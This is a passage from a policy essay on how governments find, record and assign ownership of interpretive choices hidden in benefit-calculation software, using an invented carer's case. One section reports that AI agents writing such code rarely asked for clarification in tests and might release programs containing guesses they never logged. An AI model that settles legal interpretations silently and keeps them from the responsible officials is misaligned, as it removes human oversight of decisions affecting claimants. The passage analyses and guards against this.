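The right to this information mainly covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. An agency might avoid providing the information by having an employee confirm each result, as staff did in the manual phases of Robodebt. The Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

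Australia will introduce a wider disclosure duty on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies will have to cover automated decisions that significantly affect people. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* advises that this may include ordinary software, even where a person makes the final decision. The policies need little detail, though. According to Mondaq, they must describe the types of decision and the types of personal information involved. "We use care dates to decide claims for carers" would probably be enough, and it would not reveal whether the program counts nights or days.

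### Must anyone assess the program before it runs?

All these explanations come after the agency has started using the program. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board introduced in 2019, requires a department to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review and a final decision made by a person.

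The directive expressly covers rules-based systems, so a benefit calculator is not exempt just because it doesn't learn from data. It makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for the assessment. But the directive is an internal government policy that binds federal departments, not provinces or cities, and Ana could not rely on it as she could on a statute.

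The questionnaire also mainly covers a system's possible effects and how the department manages them. A department could describe the effects of a carers' benefit accurately, consult its lawyers and publish the result without anyone asking what counts as half a month.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, public bodies will have to assess how a system would affect fundamental rights before using it. People will also have a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them.

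These duties cover only an "AI system", which the Act defines partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes systems that automatically carry out operations based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". On that wording, the program that decides Ana's claim is not an AI system, and neither was Robodebt's averaging or the Universal Credit calculation that the Court of Appeal considered in 2020. The Dutch model that picked parents for checks would probably count, because it was trained on past applications.

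It is unclear whether the definition covers legal software such as DataLex, which draws inferences from encoded legislation, because the same recital treats inference from encoded knowledge as an AI technique.

The exclusion becomes harder to apply if an AI agent reads the statute and writes the rule that compares Ana's nights with half of the month. A person no longer defines the rule alone, so the agency cannot rely on the recital's words. The agency can still argue that the finished program infers nothing, because it divides two numbers and compares the result with 0.5, as it would if a human had written the line. On this view, only the agent is an AI system, and the agent writes code but does not decide anyone's eligibility.

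On the other hand, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition link the words "infers how to generate outputs" to the phase in which developers build a system, and the agent did infer the rule while building the program. This reading would require an advance assessment of the programs most likely to contain choices that no human made. But it would subject two identical programs to different legal requirements depending on who wrote them. It is also unclear whether an official who changed one variable name in the agent's draft, or approved every line, would have "defined" the rules.

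The first reading seems stronger for a program that never changes in use, because the definition describes the system, not its author. But neither the recital nor the guidelines are binding, so an agency that lets an agent write its rules has to decide for itself whether the Act applies, which is also an interpretive choice.

### Australia's new rule for the disability scheme

Australia has adopted a different kind of duty for one programme, the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and its agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill amending the scheme, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

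The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the automation sections of the bill. The department's summary of the last Senate amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no changes to those sections.

Only the agency's chief executive can authorise a program to take administrative action, and the chief executive cannot delegate that power. The law treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's action, which deals with the problem in *Pintarich*. The chief executive can also replace a result that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the correction. Existing rights of review remain. Where the scheme's legislation already requires a notice, the notice must say that a computer program took the action.

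If the program exercises a discretion, makes an evaluative judgement or forms a "state of mind", such as being satisfied that a claim is valid, the chief executive must also first issue a *standard operating procedure instrument*. This lists circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. Every circumstance has to be objective enough for a computer to detect, and any case that doesn't fit goes to a person. For example, the instrument might have the program approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the person's plan. The agency has to publish a draft seven days before the chief executive makes the instrument, and the final version, which the program must follow, goes on the public register of legislation.

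If Ana's benefit worked this way, the wording of the statute would decide whether she could see the choice:

- Suppose the statute pays carers when the chief executive "is satisfied" that they have the child for at least half of the month. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so the instrument has to give an objective test, such as half of the nights. Carers' groups could read it a week before it took effect.
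- Suppose the statute simply pays carers who have the child for at least half of the month. Nobody has to be satisfied of anything, so there may be no instrument. The chief executive could not add the choice of nights to an existing one either, because an instrument may deal only with evaluative determinations.

The choice and the money at stake are the same in both versions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing also notes that a program generally needs no statutory authority if it only helps a human decision-maker, for instance by doing a calculation. Those calculations can also contain interpretive choices.

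Critics thought the bill allowed too much automation. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research group at the University of Technology Sydney, told a parliamentary inquiry in May that the bill weakened protections for human discretion and oversight. In June, UTS (2026) objected that the bill let the minister or chief executive of the day decide what the guidance contained, and warned that a program could decide a person's support needs. The government later added the seven-day publication rule in response to concerns raised at the inquiry.

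According to the memorandum, people will still handle truly subjective cases. This is convincing for late claims but less so for support needs, because somebody could turn those into an objective checklist, much as the law students in Escher's experiment turned a "minimal standard of living" into the poverty line. The bill did not list the sections on the new style of support plan among those open to automation, but the minister can add them later by an instrument that parliament may disallow.

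The final amendments also changed debt recovery. The agency must tell people that a debt exists and why, give participants 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover the money. Someone who has not kept a record in the required format can offer other evidence. Parliament has partly decided how to treat missing records, a decision a programmer might otherwise have made.

### The general framework is still unfinished

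Nothing comparable yet covers the rest of the Australian government. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and in 2023 the government agreed to, Brookes reports in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 ministers listed the framework among the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* but did not say what it would contain. That September, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General said consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

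Chaney, an independent, introduced her own bill on 7 September, though the government is unlikely to support it. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says it would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, let people override it in high-risk decisions and offer a fast review.

She argues that aged care shows the need for a general law. By her account, officials could not override the algorithm that set older people's funding for most of a year, and they can now do so only when a result is "clearly incorrect". That power would hardly help Ana, because counting nights is a defensible reading. The NDIS test of "correct or preferable" is more useful, since it seems to let the chief executive replace a lawful result with a better one. But the chief executive would be correcting one result at a time, and the program would go on counting nights for everyone else.

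### Which duties reach the choice itself

The table assumes that each duty applied to Ana's benefit and that people, not an AI agent, wrote the program.

| Duty | Would it reveal that the program counts nights? | Would anyone have to justify counting nights? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominating a responsible official (Australia) | No | Only if she challenges her refusal |
| Publishing choices, data and assumptions (Netherlands) | Yes, if the agency knows it made the choice | If somebody contests it in court |
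| Explaining an algorithmic decision (France) | Yes, on request | No |
| Publishing the rules behind main algorithms (France) | Yes, if the published rules are detailed enough | No |
| Explaining the logic involved (EU data protection law) | Probably, if the decision was fully automated | No |
| Describing automated decisions in a privacy policy (Australia) | No | No |
| Impact assessment (Canada) | Not necessarily | No |
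| High-risk duties (EU AI Act) | No, because the program is probably not an AI system | No |
| Standard operating procedure instrument (NDIS) | Yes, if the statute calls for a judgement or a state of mind | The chief executive must be satisfied with it, but the instrument need not give reasons |

The Dutch ruling, the French publication duty and the NDIS instrument require the agency to publish without waiting for a request, so they can reveal the choice to everyone it affects. The individual explanations under French and EU law can also reveal it, but each covers only one person's case. None of the nine duties requires the agency to list the readings it rejected, so Ana could learn that the program counts nights without learning that anyone had considered counting days.

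## Getting each choice to a named owner

Ana's agency could publish the readings it rejected without waiting for a law to require it, but it would first have to identify them. It would need a routine for finding the choices in a program, recording them, taking each one to somebody with the authority to settle it, testing the program against the answer, publishing the result, and reopening the choice when complaints, appeals or new law give a reason to. Dutch agencies already follow parts of this routine.

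### Wetsanalyse: finding choices by working through cases

From 2012 the Dutch tax authority developed *wetsanalyse* ("law analysis"), a method for turning legislation into software specifications. According to Wendbare Wetsuitvoering, a platform for Dutch practitioners, the authority developed it because an agency's translation of a law depended on the individual translator, who usually looked at it from a single discipline, such as law or IT.

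In *Law Analysis for a practicable execution of legislation with IT systems*, Ausems, Bulles and Lokin summarise the method in six steps. A team of lawyers, analysts and developers decides which legislation to cover, then labels each provision to show who holds a right, who has the matching duty, and on what condition. It defines every term and tests the definitions on examples. If the law and the agency's policy leave something open, the team takes the gap to the responsible unit. Finally, it builds a formal model. In Ana's case, somebody would have to write down what "half of the month" means before programming began.

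Bulles and van der Hoven (2024) report in *Doorontwikkelingen en voortschrijdend inzicht in Wetsanalyse* that teams often followed the method's steps as a fixed procedure, and that this did not work as hoped in several projects. As a result, they now start with one practical case and finish it before taking the next. For each event in the case, the team sets out the event, its legal consequences, and the legal position before and after it.

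The team needs some borderline cases as well as the representative ones that Bulles and van der Hoven recommend. A representative family may have the child for 20 nights, which is more than half of July however anyone counts, so the team can work through that case without deciding what counts as a day. If the team starts with a child arriving at Ana's home on the evening of 3 July, it soon has to decide whether that day counts.

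For old programs, the search for choices has to start from the program and work back to the law. KCBR's *(ICT-)Uitvoeringsgericht wetgeven* (2026), a Dutch government guide to drafting laws that agencies can carry out, warns that agencies sometimes put choices straight into code, database queries or technical documents. Nobody can then check those choices, and they may stay in use after a change in the law has made them illegitimate. The guide suggests comparing an existing system's behaviour with a fresh analysis of the law.

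### Encoding the same rule twice

In *double encoding*, two teams or agents encode the same text without seeing each other's work. The agency runs both programs on the same generated cases and examines every difference.

Both programs have to accept the same facts, but the agency can spoil the exercise in how it supplies them. If it gives both teams a form with a box for "nights in care", it has already decided for them what counts as a night. It should give them the times the child arrived and left instead. For the same reason, the teams should not agree on a vocabulary beforehand, which the coders in the Australian copyright experiment did before their second week.

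The cases also need to vary. Suppose one team requires at least half the nights in a month and the other requires at least 15. Their programs can disagree only in months of 28 or 31 days, so an agency that generated cases only for June would miss the difference. The agency should also leave some facts out of the cases to see how each program handles missing evidence.

A lawyer then sorts the differences into bugs and interpretive choices.

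Even if the two drafts match, there may still have been a choice, especially if both came from the same model. In that case it is probably better to tell the second agent to look for the strongest alternative to the obvious reading. The drafts are then no longer independent, but the agency wants to find choices, not measure how often people think of them.

Encodings can also agree because one borrowed from the other. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) includes a version of section 121, the American rule on home sales, in Logical English, a programming language that resembles ordinary English. For one ambiguous condition, the encoding follows the meaning that Catala's developers assumed the drafters intended. Anyone who compared the two programs would find that they agree on a point the text leaves open.

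### An entry in the interpretation register

Once the agency has found the choice between nights and days, an official can record it. The entry below continues the invented example.

| Field | Entry 14 |
| --- | --- |
| Source text | "for at least half of the month" |
| Readings | A: nights, as a share of the month. B: calendar days touched, as a share of the month. C: at least 15 nights in any month. |
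| Deciding case | A child stays from the evening of 3 July to the morning of 18 July (15 nights, 16 days). A refuses the carer; B and C pay. |
| People and money affected | About 3,000 carers in July, at €200 each. B or C would cost €600,000 more than A that month. Not yet estimated: carers with several short visits, who gain under B. |
| Chosen reading | A |
| Reason | Each night belongs to one home, so two carers' shares add up to 100%. B counts handover days twice. C requires 48.4% of July but 53.6% of a 28-day February, although the text says "half". |
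| Main argument against | A parent who works nights and has the child all day may get nothing. Entry 15 deals with this. |
| Owner | Karin Holt, director of family benefits policy, under a written delegation from the minister |
| Date | Approved 12 March 2026 |
| Code | `nights_in_care / days_in_month >= 0.5` |
| Review trigger | An amendment to the rule, a court or tribunal ruling on it, ten complaints in a month, or 12 March 2027, whichever comes first |

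Holt can understand the deciding case without reading any code. The argument against is included so that a later official, or Ana's lawyer, does not have to rediscover it. The figures will often be rough, so the official should also write down what nobody has estimated.

### Finding somebody with authority

KCBR names who should lead each activity. Policy staff and legislative lawyers lead at the start, and the agency's specialists take over later. When the team finds hidden or missing policy, the guide advises listing it and deciding which team member is best placed to take it up.

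That gets the work done, but the person best able to work on a question may have no authority to answer it. A lawyer at the agency may know more about care arrangements than anyone at the ministry, but only the ministry has the authority to decide how to calculate the benefit. The Dutch childcare rule came from officials in the wrong ministry. This is why Holt's entry cites her delegation as well as her job title.

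The guide also aims for consensus within the team about what the law means. Consensus is useful, but a team that agrees on "nights" after an afternoon of discussion may leave no sign that anyone argued for "days". The team should record the disagreement even after settling it.

A director cannot consider every choice separately, so the agency has to sort them. It could estimate each choice's total cost and the largest loss to any one person, then let one official approve all choices that fall below a set limit on both. The total is not enough on its own, because a choice that costs little overall can still cost one person a lot, as rounding did for the Australian father.

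When two bodies both claim a choice, or neither wants it, their senior officials have to agree on an owner before launch. Otherwise whoever controls the code will decide by default.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Burdon and colleagues define an interpretive ambiguity as a point where a plain reading of a clause does not produce a determinate outcome, so the reader has to consult material outside it. An agent should therefore create a register entry whenever it has to look beyond the clause, or guess, to finish a line of code. Whether it should also stop depends on what happens next.

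| Situation | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- |
| The clause has several readings, and the code will run only on invented cases | Log a provisional reading, keep the other readings as runnable versions, and continue |
| An owner has already approved a rule for this kind of choice, such as rounding to the cent | Follow the rule and cite the approval |
| The code is about to decide real claims, and a reading is still provisional | Stop and ask |
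| The agent would have to turn an official's judgement, such as "hardship", into a number or a list | Stop and ask |
| A document or figure is missing, or two provisions conflict | Stop and ask |
| The program in use follows a different reading from the one the agent prefers | Stop and ask, because a switch may be a policy decision |

Under these rules, an agent can draft most of a program in a day without waiting for an owner to answer the questions, but waiting for those answers delays the launch.

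Agents rarely asked for clarification in the AM-Bench tests, so instructions alone will not be enough. The agency should also set up its release system to reject any program with a provisional entry in the register. This would stop an agent from releasing a program that contains a guess it logged, but it would not catch guesses the agent never logged.

The question also has to reach the right person. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current agent protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is responsible. The agent should therefore send its question to the owner named in the register, not to the programmer supervising it.

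A good question is one an official can answer without technical help. For example: "A carer has a child for 15 nights in July, spanning 16 calendar days. Should the carer be paid? The statute supports either answer. The decision affects about 3,000 carers and €600,000 a month. For now, the draft counts nights."

### RegelSpraak and test cases from policy staff

The Dutch tax authority writes many of its rules in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch that people can read and software can run. *RegelSpraak* (Corsius, Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues, 2021) traces the language to a small team that started work in 2007. The team converted more than 2,300 existing rules from spreadsheets before it began writing rules directly from legislation.

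Every rule states a result, then the conditions for it. Imitated in English, Ana's rule might be: "The benefit of a carer must be set to €200 if the number of nights in care is at least half of the number of days in the month." A policy officer who has never programmed could read that and ask why the rule uses nights.

Tax specialists, rule analysts and developers study a new law together and draw up test cases. The analysts write the rules, and then a tax expert, who can catch a mistake before it affects a taxpayer, checks whether the rules give the right results. Software then translates the rules into the code that the tax authority uses, and the team runs the tests again.

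In its review of COHUBICOL's *RegelSpraak*, the research project that also criticised Catala observes that the test cases themselves contain assumptions about how to reason legally, a weakness they share with OpenFisca's. A register helps here, because the agency can require test cases that separate the readings in each entry:

| Test case | A: share of nights | B: share of days | C: 15 nights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
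| One stay of 20 nights in July | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| One stay of 15 nights in July | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| One stay of 14 nights in a 28-day February | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The tests in the bottom two rows are enough to identify which reading the program uses, but even a hundred tests like the one in the top row would not be.

COHUBICOL also warns that the people who write RegelSpraak rules may lack the legal authority to decide what those rules mean. The language has no place to record who does have that authority. According to *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025), the tax authority designed RegelSpraak for the calculations in tax law and does not use it to describe powers, rights and duties.

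### Publishing the choice and reopening it

When COHUBICOL reviewed the language, the tax authority had not published the rules it runs, so outsiders could not check them. Mowbray and colleagues want people to be able to trace encodings to their legal sources, and want somebody to be accountable for them. A public register would also list the rejected readings. Ana's letter could then read: "You had the child for 15 of 31 nights. We count nights, not calendar days. If we counted days, you would have received €200. See entry 14."

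*Law as Code*, from Germany's innovation agency SPRIND, proposes that the state publish an official executable version of the law to replace the separate translations that agencies and companies make now. This would save a lot of repeated work but remove the disagreements between translations that can reveal a choice of interpretation. The state should therefore do its double encoding before it publishes, and release the register with the code.

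Publishing the choices is useful only if people can get them reopened. Staff should mark every complaint and appeal with the number of the entry it concerns. Otherwise, an agency can correct one carer's payment after another without noticing that all the complaints concern the same line of code. When a review trigger occurs, the owner should have to confirm or change the reading by a deadline and give reasons either way.

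If Holt changes the reading to days, the agency can use version B, which it kept, to recalculate past months and list everyone who lost money. If parliament amends the rule, staff can follow the link from the source text to the entry and the code to see what to revise. KCBR counts this traceability among the main aims of wetsanalyse.

### Checks on draft laws

It would be easier to settle the choice while drafters can still add the word "nights". Several governments now check whether draft laws are ready for digital administration. Austria's ministries received a tool for this in August 2026. According to APA-OTS's *Pröll* (2026), drafters use it to check whether people can complete a procedure electronically, whether agencies can reuse data they already hold, and how much can be automated. Ana's rule would probably pass such a check and still have two readings, since a program can easily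 calculate either.

Germany introduced its Digitalcheck in 2023. Drafters complete a form, Digitalcheck's *Dokumentation der Digitaltauglichkeit* (2026), and send it to the National Regulatory Control Council, an independent advisory body that checks whether their account is traceable. The form describes itself as a formal last step, which is late to discover that a sentence has two meanings.

The council wants drafters to use the check at the beginning, and to draw diagrams such as decision trees. A decision tree could help with rules like Ana's, because whoever draws it has to write something in the box where the program tests for half of the month. Nationaler Normenkontrollrat's *Jahresbericht 2025 des Nationalen Normenkontrollrates* (2025) reports that 546 drafts went through the check in the two years to June 2025. Of these, 240 were relevant to digital administration, and drafters produced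 diagrams for only 74 of those, or 31%.

### Unread, overlong and ignored

Owners may sign without reading. The German council is an expert body whose job is to examine drafts, yet in each of those two years ministries sent it more than a fifth of them with less than five days for review. A benefits director with 40 entries to approve by Friday will probably approve all 40. The agency can make it harder to approve without reading by giving the director the deciding case without a recommended answer, so the director has to decide. It could also occasionally plant an entry with an obvious error, as Catala's developers did with their law students, to see whether anyone notices.

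If a director signs off on an interpretation without reading it, a tribunal at least knows whom to question. But the signature doesn't record the reason for the interpretation, and the director may end up defending one that a programmer chose.

At 20 minutes per entry, an owner would need 100 hours to review a register of 300 entries, but less than seven to review the 20 most important. Sorting the entries by money and by the largest individual loss makes the register usable, although a choice can end up at the bottom of the list because its estimate is bad.

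The agency also has to consider the paperwork its staff already have. *How we work at the Centre for Better Regulation* is an account by DigitalService, the German government's digital unit, of its work since 2023. It describes a patchwork of checklists and guidelines that overwhelms drafters more than it helps them, and concludes that formal requirements are not enough unless working practices also change. A register that replaced part of the requirements document would have a better chance of being used than an additional form.

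It is harder to deal with officials who read an entry and ignore it, as Robodebt officials did with legal advice. A register cannot force them to act, but it can make inaction more awkward if nobody can delete an entry and an ombudsman or auditor automatically receives a copy.

While a choice has no approved answer, the agency could also pay claimants under the reading that favours them and collect no debt that depends on the other reading. This would give the owner a reason to answer, since delay in Ana's case would cost the treasury up to €600,000 a month. The agency would need legal authority for these payments and would have to promise not to recover them. Without that promise, carers could end up in debt because an official was slow to answer.

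### Little evidence that people are better off

None of the Dutch, German or Austrian accounts compares the number of wrong decisions before and after an agency adopted these methods. Corsius and colleagues write that teams using RegelSpraak now often detect flaws early, but give no figures, and the authority had evaluated the language with its users only informally. COHUBICOL found no report of independent verification. Bulles and van der Hoven draw on their own experience and do not count errors. The German figures count the drafts that went through the check and do not measure whether the resulting laws worked better.

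Staff elsewhere in the Dutch tax authority began developing wetsanalyse in 2012, but the Benefits department went on applying the all-or-nothing rule for years afterwards. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone used the method on that rule, so this doesn't show that the method failed. But an organisation can evidently have a good method for analysing legislation and still not examine its own most harmful interpretation.

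Independent encoding has somewhat better support as a way to find bugs, such as the missing overseas exception that Catala's developers found. There is no comparable evidence that sending an interpretive choice to a named owner improves it.

Once an agency had a register, it could start collecting some evidence of how complete the register was. Whenever an appeal or complaint depended on a choice that was not in the register, staff could add the choice and count it as a miss. If people were still appealing and complaining as often as before, a falling number of misses would suggest that the agency was getting better at finding its choices. The count would leave out choices that nobody had challenged.
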